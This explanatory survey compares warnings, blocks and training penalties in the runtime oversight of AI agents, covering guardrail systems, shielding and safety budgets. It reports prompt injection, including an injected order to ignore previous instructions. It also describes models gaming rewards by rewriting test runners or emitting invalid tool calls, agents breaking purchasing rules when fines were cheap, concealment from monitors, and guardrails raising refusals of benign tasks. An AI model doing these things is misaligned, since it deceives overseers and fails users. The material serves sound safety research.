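# Warnings and penalties in the runtime oversight of AI agents

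## What counts as a warning, a penalty and a block

An AI agent is a program in which a language model does a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email, and reading the results. Runtime oversight means checking those actions while the agent works, before or just after each one takes effect. It matters most when an action is hard to undo. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of agents that delete backups or overwrite configuration files.

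An overseer that expects an agent's action to cause a problem can tell the agent about the problem (a warning), stop the action (a block) or attach a negative consequence to it (a penalty). Researchers use these words loosely. A "penalty" may be a sentence in a prompt in one paper and a number in a training run in another, and the two work quite differently.

### Where oversight can act

Most language-model agents run in a loop. At each step the model writes a plan and chooses a tool call, the tool returns an observation, and all of this joins the history that the model reads at the next step. A monitor is whatever checks whether an action is unsafe. It can be a fixed rule, such as a search for anything shaped like a phone number, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, or a second language model that reads the transcript and gives a score. A guardrail is a monitor plus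 a rule for what happens when it flags an action, so the same monitor can trigger a warning, a block or a penalty.

Oversight before an action can prevent harm but has to rely on a proposal, while oversight afterward can use the real outcome but may come too late. In Sun and colleagues' system, the monitor reads the user's task, the history, the proposed plan and action, and the list of available tools before anything runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to interrupt an agent beyond a plain yes or no: pause it, escalate to a human, narrow its permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll it back. Rolling back works better for a database entry than for a published document, which someone may already have copied.

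The last opportunity comes in training, when a developer can use recorded attempts and the monitor's verdicts on them to adjust the model. The developer can lower the reward for a flagged attempt, or screen it, which means dropping it from the training data.

### Information, constraint and incentive

Notation from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, lets us state the differences between a warning, a penalty and a block precisely. At each step, the agent is in a state s (for a language model, roughly its current input text) and takes an action a. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in that state. The environment or a grader returns a reward r, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

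A warning gives the agent new information without removing any of its available actions. It adds a message w to the state, so the agent then chooses actions according to π(a | s, w).

A block changes what the agent can do. The flagged action does not take effect, whatever probability the policy gives it.

A penalty changes what the agent is rewarded for. Let f be 1 if the monitor flags the action and 0 otherwise, and let λ (lambda) set the size of the penalty. The penalised reward is then

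r' = r − λ·f

The choice of λ affects whether cheating can still get a higher reward than an honest failure. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, uses a graded version of this formula, in which the monitor returns a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, so a program that cheats to pass them gets 1 minus λ times the score. If λ is 1 or less, the penalty reduces the reward for cheating but can't push it below the 0 that an honest failure gets, and may leave it higher.

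Informing an agent and constraining it provide different kinds of assurance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an instruction in a prompt makes a violation less likely but does not enforce the rule when the agent breaks it, whereas a block prevents every course of action that includes the forbidden step. But the block covers only that step, so an agent that cannot use the publishing tool may still be able to email the file.

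Many guardrails combine features of warnings and blocks. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses a guardrail that withholds a flagged action and sends back a short explanation, after which the agent proposes a new action from the same state. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) let the agent retry up to a set limit, then permanently block the call and alert a human. Designers often call such messages "feedback", the same word they use for pure advice. A message is a warning if the guardrail would let the original action through when the agent repeated it unchanged. If the guardrail would stop the action again, the message is the reason attached to a block.

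### One report, four interventions

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between advice and enforcement with an example. A user asks an agent to publish an aggregate report, which should contain only group totals and averages, but the draft still contains personal identifiers. With no outside check, the agent may notice the problem itself or may submit the draft as it stands. The table extends the example to the interventions defined above.

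| Intervention | What reaches the agent | What happens to the draft | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A note that the draft appears to contain personal identifiers | The agent can still publish it | It redacts the draft, asks the user, or publishes anyway |
| Silent block | No explanation; the publishing call has no effect | It stays unpublished | It retries, looks for another route, or gives up |
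| Block with a reason | A refusal that mentions the identifiers | It stays unpublished | It redacts the draft and submits it for a fresh check |
| Penalty in training | Nothing during the attempt | It goes out, normally inside a simulation | A later update should make similar attempts less likely |

The silent block comes from older work on reinforcement learning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, placed a shield, a component that removes or replaces unsafe actions, between a learner and its environment, and noted that the learner need not know the shield is there. That is convenient for a controller that opens and closes a valve, but it deprives a language-model agent of an explanation it could have used.

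The penalty row looks odd beside the others because a training penalty affects only the agent's later attempts, not the one in progress. The draft still goes out unless the developer also applies a block.

### What a penalty means when the weights do not change

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write an agent's policy as π_θ(· | c), where θ is the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and c is its context (the text it currently reads). Experience can change later behaviour through either one, but in most deployed agents it can change only the context. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, write that developers usually freeze the weights at deployment and update them rarely, if ever, so an agent that solves a hard request today starts from zero when the same request returns tomorrow.

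Subtracting λ from a reward has no effect in a session where no training step uses the result. A penalty for a deployed language model can only be an announced consequence, a real loss, or a training signal that a developer applies later.

An announced consequence reaches the model as text in its context, and the model may treat it as one more fact to weigh. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under a rule that large purchases must come from certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. The fine equaled the saving, so any chance of escaping the audit made the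 violation cheaper on average. With a large fine and a likely audit, compliance returned to 100%. Five of the twelve models complied every time with or without the small fine, so the effect is not universal. The company would have paid the fine, not the agent, so the experiment tests how models reason about costs more than how they respond to threats against themselves.

A real loss takes away an agent's credits, standing or session during deployment, as when Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent after repeated blocks. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested sanctions in a simulated town of ten agents that could steal, punch, intimidate and commit arson. In one of its studies, the median time before a sanctioned agent offended again was about one game hour, or roughly one turn. When the system refused the criminal actions beforehand, no crimes took place.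 These results are clear evidence that prevention worked in that town, but weaker evidence that sanctions fail in general, because all ten agents ran on a single Grok model and one of them, whose profile told it to stir up conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) suggests the same. Its agents compete for karma by choosing content to post, and they can have posts removed. They picked harmful content in 63.3% of rounds that followed a removal and in 34.5% of rounds that followed a round without one. The rounds after a removal probably include more of the agents that were already inclined to choose harmful content, because the two agents that chose it most often also had many removals. The difference therefore doesn't show that removals made agents choose harmful content more often.

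The training signal is the only one of these to which the formula r' = r − λ·f literally applies. The delay can be short. The coding company Cursor turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and can release an updated version every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Weights are usually frozen during deployment, but some research systems update them between tasks.

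Feedback can change an agent's later behaviour even when the model's weights are frozen, provided that something carries the feedback into the next session. Tablan and colleagues gave agents an external memory and told them after each banking task only whether they had succeeded. With Mistral Large, success on a single attempt rose to 1.6 times the level without memory. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that replaying past attempts in the context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and that adding weight updates brought it to 51.6%. Both experiments measured success at tasks rather than obedience to limits.

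### Wrong flags and gamed rewards

Every intervention is subject to its monitor's errors. A false positive is a harmless action that the monitor flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. In the report example, flagging a draft because it names the city's mayor would be a false positive, and passing a draft that lists patients by initials and date of birth would be a false negative.

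Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, set theirs at a 5% false positive rate, meaning that the monitor flagged 5% of harmless examples in a validation set. Even at this rate, most flags can be wrong when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor catches 8 of those. It also flags about 50 harmless actions, so roughly six in every seven flags are wrong.

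The harm from a wrong flag depends on what follows it. A mistaken warning wastes some attention and may prompt a needless revision. A mistaken block holds up legitimate work. A mistaken penalty in training makes the model less likely to repeat something it did correctly, and the effect can last beyond that attempt.

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the task or its grading instead of doing what the designer intended. In the coding environment that Wong and colleagues built, a model earns most of its reward when its program passes a set of tests. But the program can redefine the function that runs the tests, so a model that finds this loophole can earn that reward without solving the problem.

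Jackson and colleagues report that when training Composer, Cursor originally discarded attempts containing an invalid tool call, an instruction the software cannot execute. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

A penalty is part of the grading, so it can be flawed too. If the monitor flags a certain kind of action with probability p, the average penalised reward for that action is r − λ·p, where r is the reward before the penalty and λ is the size of the penalty. The average penalty therefore depends on how likely the action is to be flagged, not on how much harm it does. A model can reduce the penalty by giving up the unwanted conduct or by making the conduct less likely to be flagged.

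### Three disputed questions

The first dispute is over how often a warning leads to a safer action. A warning works only if the agent acts on it, and an agent that receives a note about identifiers may redact them, change something irrelevant, or publish anyway.

Critics of penalties worry about concealment, where an agent continues the unwanted conduct but makes it harder for the monitor to detect. An agent trained with a penalty for publishing identifiers might learn to remove them, or it might learn to encode them in a form the monitor does not recognise. Under what conditions does training with penalties lead to concealment, and can warnings and explained blocks lead to it too?

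Recovery means finishing the legitimate part of the task safely after an intervention. The user in the example wanted a report, so a guardrail that keeps the identifiers private but leaves the user with nothing to publish has only partly succeeded. Can agents recover, and does that depend on whether they received a warning, a bare refusal or a reason?

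## The case for warning the agent and letting it revise

The argument for warnings is that a flagged task is often only partly unsafe. In the aggregate report example, only the personal identifiers are a problem, and an agent that knows this can remove them and publish the rest. Sun and colleagues make this argument about agent guardrails in general. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) make it in *ToolSafe* against what they call "detect-and-abort" systems, which end the run as soon as they find a problem.

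The argument fits prompt injection especially well. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output. The user has done nothing wrong, and the agent can still complete the user's task if it ignores the planted text. In one of Sun and colleagues' test cases, a user asks an agent to test the aerodynamics of a new aircraft design in a wind tunnel, and the attacker adds an order to ignore previous instructions and use a different tool. If the agent refuses everything, it stops the attack but also fails to run the test the user asked for.

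Sun and colleagues found that existing guardrails rarely kept the agent on the user's task. On Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated tasks with injected instructions, the guardrails detected 58.57% of the attacks on average. They blocked fewer than 37.26% of the detected attacks, and the agent kept to the user's original task in less than 2.31% of those cases.

### How TRIAD turns a flag into a revision

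Sun and colleagues' own system, TRIAD (June 2026), checks the agent's plan before every tool call and has a third verdict for plans that are worth fixing. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent writes a short plan, p, and proposes an action, a, which consists of a tool and its arguments. Nothing runs yet.
2. A guardrail model, Tri-Guard, reads the proposal and its context, and returns written feedback, e, and a decision: Proceed, Update or Refuse.
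3. After Proceed, the tool runs, and the plan, action and result join the history. After Refuse, the agent receives the feedback with an instruction to call no tools and to explain why it can't comply, and the run ends.
4. After Update, TRIAD adds the feedback to a temporary copy of the agent's context. The agent then writes a new plan and action, drawn from π(· | H, p, a, e), where H is the history so far.
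5. Tri-Guard checks the new proposal in the same way. If it returns Update three times at the same step, the run ends and the tool never runs.

The feedback has a fixed structure that covers what the user asked for, where the agent's reasoning went wrong, what the proposed action would do, how that departs from the user's goal, and which unsafe instructions appeared along the way. In the wind-tunnel case, the agent would be told that the order to use a different tool did not come from the user's request. The feedback disappears from the context once an action passes, but the injected text stays in the history, so the agent still sees the attacker's instructions as it continues working.

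These loops are usually short. Over 12,075 rounds of checking, Tri-Guard returned Update 1,885 times. In 93.4% of those cases the next check ended the loop, and only 2.5% reached the limit. A Refuse also ends the loop, so the 93.4% figure measures how long the loops last rather than how often agents repaired their plans.

To build Tri-Guard, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on data from 5,288 recorded agent runs, with feedback written by the larger GPT-5.4. A harmless run gets the label Proceed, and a run that carries out a harmful request gets Refuse. A run in which the agent followed an injected instruction gets Update, because the user's legitimate goal can still be met.

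### What the feedback adds to TRIAD's results

Sun and colleagues paired 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions and ran four agents on them. Indirect injection places the attacker's text in a tool's output, while direct injection places it in the user's request. They counted an attack as successful if the agent used the attacker's tool, even if it later backed out, and a task as successful only if the agent finished all of it.

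Averaged over the four agents and both kinds of injection, attack success fell from 74.45% with no guardrail to 10.42% with TRIAD. Task success rose from 28.45% to 68.60%.

Any guardrail that stops the attack would produce some of that rise, since an agent that obeys the attacker often abandons the user's task. A more telling comparison is with a guardrail that stops attacks equally well but was not trained to give three-way feedback, so Sun and colleagues put TS-Guard, the guardrail model from ToolSafe, into the TRIAD framework. The table gives task success under indirect injection, with attack success in brackets.

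| Agent | No guardrail | TRIAD with TS-Guard | TRIAD with Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.57% (99.49%) | 0.59% (4.24%) | 61.59% (6.05%) |
| Kimi-2.5 | 57.72% (60.17%) | 30.61% (4.38%) | 75.14% (7.70%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 36.39% (88.72%) | 13.21% (4.00%) | 81.25% (6.08%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.42% (27.43%) | 52.28% (3.50%) | 72.75% (11.37%) |

With Qwen3-32B, both guardrails stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent finished 0.59% of its tasks with TS-Guard and 61.59% with Tri-Guard. The difference is mostly due to refusals, which occurred in 94.63% of cases with TS-Guard and 13.90% with Tri-Guard. GPT-5.1 benefited much less. It already resisted most indirect injections, and Tri-Guard raised its task success by only about two percentage points over no guardrail. Agents that can recognise an injection by themselves probably gain less from a warning.

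However, some of the gap may come from a difference in instructions rather than in the quality of the feedback. TS-Guard has no Update verdict, so TRIAD uses a different message with it, which allows the agent to either refuse or revise. The Update message is an instruction to revise and carry on.

The untrained Qwen3.5-9B, from which Sun and colleagues built Tri-Guard, is a closer match because it can return all three verdicts. With it as the guardrail, Qwen3-32B completed 4.80% of its tasks under indirect injection. The untrained model detected the risks but tended to return Refuse, which ends the task. Much of TRIAD's gain therefore seems to come from a guardrail that has learned when a task is worth continuing, and only part from the explanation.

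Letting the agent continue also carries some risk. Averaged over the four agents, attack success under direct injection was 13.04% with Tri-Guard and 5.56% with the untrained model, because a task that goes on gives the attack another chance. On the 51 ordinary tasks with no attack, agents did nearly as well with TRIAD as without it. But on AgentHarm, a benchmark that includes both harmful and benign tasks, Qwen3-32B's refusal rate on benign tasks rose from 1.14% to 17.05%. The checks also raised the average time per step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds.

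### Testing the explanation separately

ToolSafe provides a better test of whether the explanation itself helps. Its guardrail, TS-Guard, outputs a short analysis of the history, judgements on whether the user's request is harmful and whether the proposed action is linked to an injected instruction, and a safety rating. Mou and colleagues kept the guardrail and the agent (Qwen2.5-14B) the same and varied only how much of this output the agent could read.

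| What the agent reads | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no guardrail) | 86.5% | 52.25% |
| The safety rating alone | 26.04% | 52.45% |
| The full output | 7.00% | 58.12% |

The bare rating accounted for most of the fall in attacks but barely helped the agent complete the user's task. Adding the explanation reduced attacks by a further 19 percentage points and raised task success by nearly six points. This is good evidence that giving reasons helps, although the gain in completed tasks is far smaller than Sun and colleagues found with Qwen3-32B.

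Mou and colleagues also compared feedback with aborting by putting TS-Guard into LlamaFirewall, an existing system that ends the run when it detects a problem. They tested both arrangements on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on tasks such as banking and travel booking. About 1% of attacks succeeded under either arrangement. A GPT-4o agent completed 26.87% of its tasks with no guardrail, 20.79% with aborting and 42.78% with feedback. LlamaFirewall also filtered the inputs, so the two arrangements differed in more than their response to a flag. On Agent Security Bench under indirect injection, the gap was much smaller, with 46.63% of tasks completed with aborting and 49.01% with feedback.

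The two research groups got conflicting results with ToolSafe. When Sun and colleagues ran the complete ToolSafe system under indirect injection, Kimi-2.5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each finished about 10% of their tasks, well below their rates with no guardrail. Mou and colleagues found that ToolSafe improved task success for both agents they tested. The groups tested different agents, and differences in software may also have contributed to the conflict. ToolSafe expects an agent to write its tool calls as plain text. GPT-5.1 often used another format, which ToolSafe's software could not read, so Sun and colleagues left that result out. Milder formatting problems may have lowered the other agents' scores.

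### Repair compared with a second attempt

Feedback can look effective simply because it gives the model another attempt. To control for this, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared revision with feedback to plain retries. They scored 4,276 written answers from four models on eight dimensions, including safety, privacy and reliability, and found 426 with an overall score below 7 out of 10. Each of these got up to three more attempts. In one condition the model started again with no explanation, and in another it received the evaluation and revised its answer.

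Retrying brought 49.1% of the answers up to the threshold, and repair with feedback brought 60.3%. Three of the eight dimensions (transparency, accountability and inclusivity) failed in more than 80% of answers and hardly improved with revision. On the other five, which Verma and colleagues call fixable, the figures were 79.8% for retrying and 86.6% for repair.

So feedback helped, but retrying without it achieved most of the same improvement. Feedback added about 11 percentage points on all eight dimensions and 7 on the fixable ones. It didn't make the answers less useful; a separate model rated the repaired answers 4.78 out of 5 and the retried ones 4.74. A third method, in which a different safety-tuned model rewrote the answer, brought 96.9% up to the threshold but reduced usefulness from 4.70 to 3.65.

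Repair also made 21 answers worse, which is 12.4% of the 169 it failed to fix and about 5% of all the answers that went through repair. The test is also somewhat circular, because the same evaluator wrote the feedback and graded the revision. A model may have learned what that evaluator rewards without writing a better answer. Verma and colleagues work for Responsible AI Labs and built the system they tested, which is another reason to want an outside replication.

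Their experiment with agents is closer to runtime oversight. It used 400 scenarios in which an agent might make an unsafe tool call, such as changing file permissions or moving money.

| Oversight | Runs with an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6% |
| A check before each tool call | 7.7% |
| The same check, with a chance to revise the plan | 7.1% |

The fall from 10.6% to 7.1% is statistically significant (p = 0.007). But revision did not significantly improve on checking alone (p = 0.614), and for GPT-5.3 the unsafe rate was slightly higher with revision.

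The experiment had little chance of finding a benefit from revision because agents made only 31 revision attempts in 1,600 runs. Even if every attempt had prevented an unsafe call, the overall rate would have moved by less than two percentage points. None of the 31 attempts led to a different unsafe call, which is encouraging, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as about 9%. The results give much clearer support for checking tool calls before they run than for explaining the verdict to the agent.

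### Hazards that the guardrail misses

In the injection experiments, a guardrail can find and point to the attacker's instructions, but many accidents involve no attacker. *OSGuard* tests for such accidents with 45 desktop tasks in which the user's instruction is harmless but the obvious way to carry it out causes damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history. Deleting all the history completes the task but also destroys data the user wanted to keep.

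Before each action, the guardrail receives the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the interface and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If the action is unrelated or unsafe, the guardrail blocks it and gives a reason, and the agent can retry up to twice. If the guardrail also rejects the third proposal, the episode ends as a failure.

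This loop made very little difference. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 safely completed 62.2% of the tasks both with and without the guardrail. With the guardrail, unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, and 4.4% of runs ended because the agent used up its retries. The agent safely completed one task that it had completed unsafely without the guardrail. The guardrail also halted one other unsafe run and one run that had succeeded without it. With only 45 tasks, changes this small could easily be due to chance.

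The likely reason is that the guardrail did not recognise the hazards, so the agent had no warning to respond to. The best guardrail, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of actions correctly on a separate set of 324 examples. On the examples taken from the altered desktop tasks, no guardrail scored above 0.48 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. An injected order to use another tool is easy to spot if a guardrail looks for it, but deleting a few extra history entries looks like ordinary progress. TRIAD's large gains may therefore not carry over to everyday mistakes.

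### Most of these warnings come with a block

TRIAD and OSGuard both withhold a flagged action until the guardrail approves a replacement, and in RAIL Guard the agent revises its plan after the system blocks a call. The guardrail would presumably block the same action again, so these messages explain a block rather than only warn the agent. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' standard set-up, the agent receives the guidance and a separate gate uses the risk assessment to decide whether the action runs. Developers who emphasize the refusal call a related design deny-and-continue.

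In TRIAD, the attack rate stayed low with either guardrail, however the agent interpreted the message, but task success depended heavily on what happened after the flag. Much of the safety probably came from the block, and much of the preserved task success from the feedback. ToolSafe seems to leave more to the agent. Mou and colleagues note that agents may fail to take in the feedback, which limits its effect on safety. That would help explain why a fuller message prevented so many more attacks. Researchers can learn how far agents follow advice they are free to ignore only by making the advice optional and comparing it with an enforced check, as Zhao and colleagues did.

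### A safety budget that the agent can see

Reinforcement learning has a counterpart in which nothing is withheld. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, let the learner see how much risk it could still afford. Each action has a safety cost l(s, a), which is zero or more, and the total over an episode must not exceed a budget d. In one of their environments, a swinging pendulum incurs costs while it is close to a forbidden angle. The remaining budget, z, becomes part of what the agent observes:

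z₀ = d

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − l(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ

Here γ is a discount factor that can make later costs count for less. Sootla and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, so the cost of each action simply comes off the budget. With a budget of 3 and actions that cost 1, 1.5 and 1, the agent would see 3, then 2, then 0.5, then −0.5. (In the actual software they divided everything by d, so that the reading starts at 1.)

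The agent chooses its actions according to π(a | s, z), where z is its remaining budget, much as a warned language model chooses according to π(a | s, w), where w is the warning. The main difference is that the agent can see its budget from the first step and become more careful as the budget runs down, while a guardrail's message arrives after something has gone wrong with a plan.

But seeing the budget gives the learner no reason to stay within it, so the method also includes a penalty. The learner tries to minimise a task cost c(s, a), and Sootla and colleagues replace this with

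c̃(s, z, a) = c(s, a) if z ≥ 0

c̃(s, z, a) = n if z < 0

where n is a large number, such as 200 in their double-pendulum task. Safety costs are never negative, so an overspent budget can't recover, and the agent pays n at every remaining step of the episode. If n were infinite, any policy with a finite total cost would have to stay within the budget with probability one. A large finite n approximates this. The guarantee applies to the finished policy, and the agent can still overspend while it is learning.

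Sootla and colleagues removed each component in turn to see what it did. Without the penalty, the agent on the double pendulum behaved much like one trained with no safety constraint. With the penalty but no view of the budget, it became too cautious, leaving much of the budget unused and doing worse at the task. On a simpler single pendulum, hiding the budget did little harm. Every run there started from nearly the same position, so the amount used by any given moment hardly varied and the agent did not need to see it.

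In this setting, the information lets the agent use the freedom it has within the limit, and the penalty gives it a reason to respect that limit. A language-model agent may need less incentive, since its earlier training may already have inclined it to avoid harm and follow instructions. Warning such an agent without penalising it relies on this assumption.

A visible budget also lets the operator change the limit after training. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets. Agents shown a random budget between 5 and 100 in each training episode stayed within the limit even more reliably. An agent that has learned one fixed limit from penalties alone has no input through which the operator could set a new one.

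Researchers have since applied safety budgets to language models, with less emphasis on informing the model. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) tracks a budget while a model generates text, and its method kept the highest cumulative cost just under the limit. Adding the budget to the state tracked by two other text-generation methods was ineffective. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), the budget covers an agent's whole workflow. Before each step, the system estimates how bad the unlikely but severe outcomes could be and compares the estimate with the remaining budget. If the step would exceed the budget, the system returns to the state before the action, removes that action from the options and samples another. This enforces the limit whether or not the agent pays attention to it.

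## The case for penalising the agent so that it learns the boundary

A system that removes or replaces every unsafe action can keep an agent safe without teaching it to avoid them. People who favour penalties see this as a weakness. An agent that is corrected without a penalty has no reason to stop proposing the action, and may take it as soon as the corrector is switched off, slow or mistaken.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) argues that a shield can keep a learner from finding out which actions are unsafe. Without a shield, the learner finds out by taking an unsafe action and receiving a negative reward. A shield blocks the action before the learner can receive that reward, so the action can look like a harmless alternative. The paper proposes an "informed shield", which blocks the unsafe action and also sends the learner a negative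 reward for it. In principle, this teaches the learner that the action is unsafe without letting it take the action.

An agent that needs fewer corrections has practical advantages. Könighofer and colleagues recommend their shield only where the agent can safely wait, because it calculates risks while the agent works, with no upper limit on how long a calculation takes. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, add that a shield may be too strict, so its operator may want to remove it once the agent has learned enough. A correction can also disrupt the task even when it prevents harm, because the agent has to continue from a step it did not choose.

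### How a shield decides what is unsafe

Alshiekh and colleagues build their shield before training starts, from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows, and the controller has to stay safe whatever the environment does. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the controller can always stay safe. An action counts as safe only if every state it could lead to is in that set.

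The shield therefore has to act early. A car heading for a cliff needs room to brake, so the shield must forbid accelerating well before the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that has to stay below 100 litres. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres a second flow in and possibly none flow out, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres, so the shield does not allow it to be opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This guarantee holds only if the model of the tank is accurate. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102.

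Alshiekh and colleagues put the shield in one of two places. The shield can come before the learner's decision and supply a list of safe actions to choose from. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this masking. Alternatively, the shield can come after the decision and replace any unsafe choice with a safe action. Krasowski and colleagues call this replacement. They also describe projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the learner's choice. If the sharpest safe turn is 20 degrees and the learner chooses 30, projection changes it to 20.

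*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software tool that offers both placements. The shield calculates the chance that an action will lead to a violation even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and compares this with a limit that the user sets, such as 1%. If every available action exceeds the limit, masking leaves only the least risky ones. With replacement, the user chooses an action, such as braking, to take the place of a rejected one. Pranger and Könighofer warn that replacement can bias what the agent learns. This can happen because the agent observes the result of an action it did not choose.

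### Scoring an action that never ran

Suppose the learner chose an unsafe action u, and the shield ran a safe action a′ instead. The learner receives the reward for a′ and updates its estimate of a′ in the usual way. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score u:

- The punishment rule gives u a negative reward of its own.
- The credit rule gives u the same reward that a′ earned.

Under both rules, the shield stays active after training. With the credit rule, the learner never has to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones, so the best policy it finds may well include some. The punishment rule teaches the learner that u is a bad choice in that state but does not guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.

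For example, a robot is walking along a path with a cliff on its right. At one spot it can step left safely and gain 5 points, or step right over the edge and lose 100 points. The shield replaces every step right with a step left.

Let Q(s, a) be the robot's estimate of what action a is worth in state s. After each attempt, the robot moves this estimate part of the way towards the score x that it has just received for the action:

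Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(x − Q(s, a))

With a learning rate α of 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, three corrected steps under the credit rule raise the value of stepping right to 2.5, 3.75 and then 4.375, approaching 5. Under the punishment rule, with a punishment of 10 points, the same three steps lower it to −5, −7.5 and then −8.75, approaching −10. The table shows where the estimates end up. Its last row uses a mixture that Krasowski and colleagues study, in which u gets the reward that a′ earned minus a penalty λ.

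| Training method | Value of stepping left | Value of stepping right | What the robot does without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 5 | 0, because it never tried this | Steps left |
| Credit rule | 5 | 5 | Has no preference |
| Punishment rule (10 points) | 5 | −10 | Steps left |
| Credit minus a penalty (λ = 1) | 5 | 4 | Steps left |

The robot trained with the credit rule never fell during training and got a perfect score. If it breaks ties at random, it will walk off the cliff half the time once the shield is gone, and its average score will drop from 5 to −47.5.

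Masking gives the right result here by luck. The robot steps left because 5 is more than 0, and its learned values contain no information about the cliff. If the safe step were worth −2, perhaps because it led to a longer route, the untried step right would have the higher value and the robot would fall. The punishment rule has the same problem at any spot the robot never reached in training, since it was never punished there, and this is one reason the rule comes with no guarantee.

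### How large the penalty has to be

The last row of the table suggests that even a small penalty can be enough. If a′ is an action the learner could have chosen for itself, it can't be worth more than the learner's best safe action. The value of choosing u then satisfies

Q(s, u) = Q(s, a′) − λ ≤ max Q(s, a) − λ

where the maximum covers all the safe actions in that state. For any λ above zero, acting safely is better than relying on a correction. In practice the estimates are noisy, so a penalty of 0.01 might make too little difference for the learner to notice.

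Krasowski and colleagues note that a shield's backup controller may use actions outside the fixed list available to some learners. Suppose the robot's own best safe step is worth only 3, while the shield's more precise step is worth 5. With a penalty of 1, stepping towards the edge is worth 4, so the robot will keep doing it to get the shield's help. The penalty must exceed 2 before the robot prefers to act safely by itself.

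### Fewer corrections while the shield stays on

Krasowski and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. After a correction, the learner could credit the original action with the outcome, credit it with the outcome minus a penalty, update only the action that ran, or update the action that ran and also penalise the original.

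Crediting the outcome minus a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections on average across the five algorithms, with both replacement and projection. Its average reward was also higher than that of learners without a shield. The table shows how four of the algorithms performed after training when the shield replaced unsafe actions with a backup controller's. The rewards are negative, so a number closer to zero is better.

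| Algorithm | Steps corrected, no penalty | Steps corrected, penalty | Reward, no penalty | Reward, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, fixed list of actions | 41% | 1% | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| PPO, continuous actions | 27% | 8% | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| SAC | 17% | 4% | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| TD3 | 5% | 5% | −0.26 | −0.20 |

For three of the four, the penalty sharply reduced the agent's reliance on the shield. This fits the cliff example, because without a penalty the learner has little reason to prefer a safe action over an unsafe one that the shield will fix. The reward usually improved too, although it got slightly worse for PPO with continuous actions.

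The benefit was less consistent when the shield picked a safe action at random. SAC then needed corrections on 5% of steps with or without a penalty, and TD3 on 12% without one and 13% with one. On an easier task, balancing a pendulum, most agents stopped needing corrections with or without penalties. Penalties seem to help most when a learner would otherwise rely heavily on the shield.

When the agent's action was replaced, updating the agent on the action that ran made performance worse, even though that action produced the reward. Krasowski and colleagues think this is because some algorithms, such as PPO, assume that their training data comes from their own current policy, and the replacement action does not.

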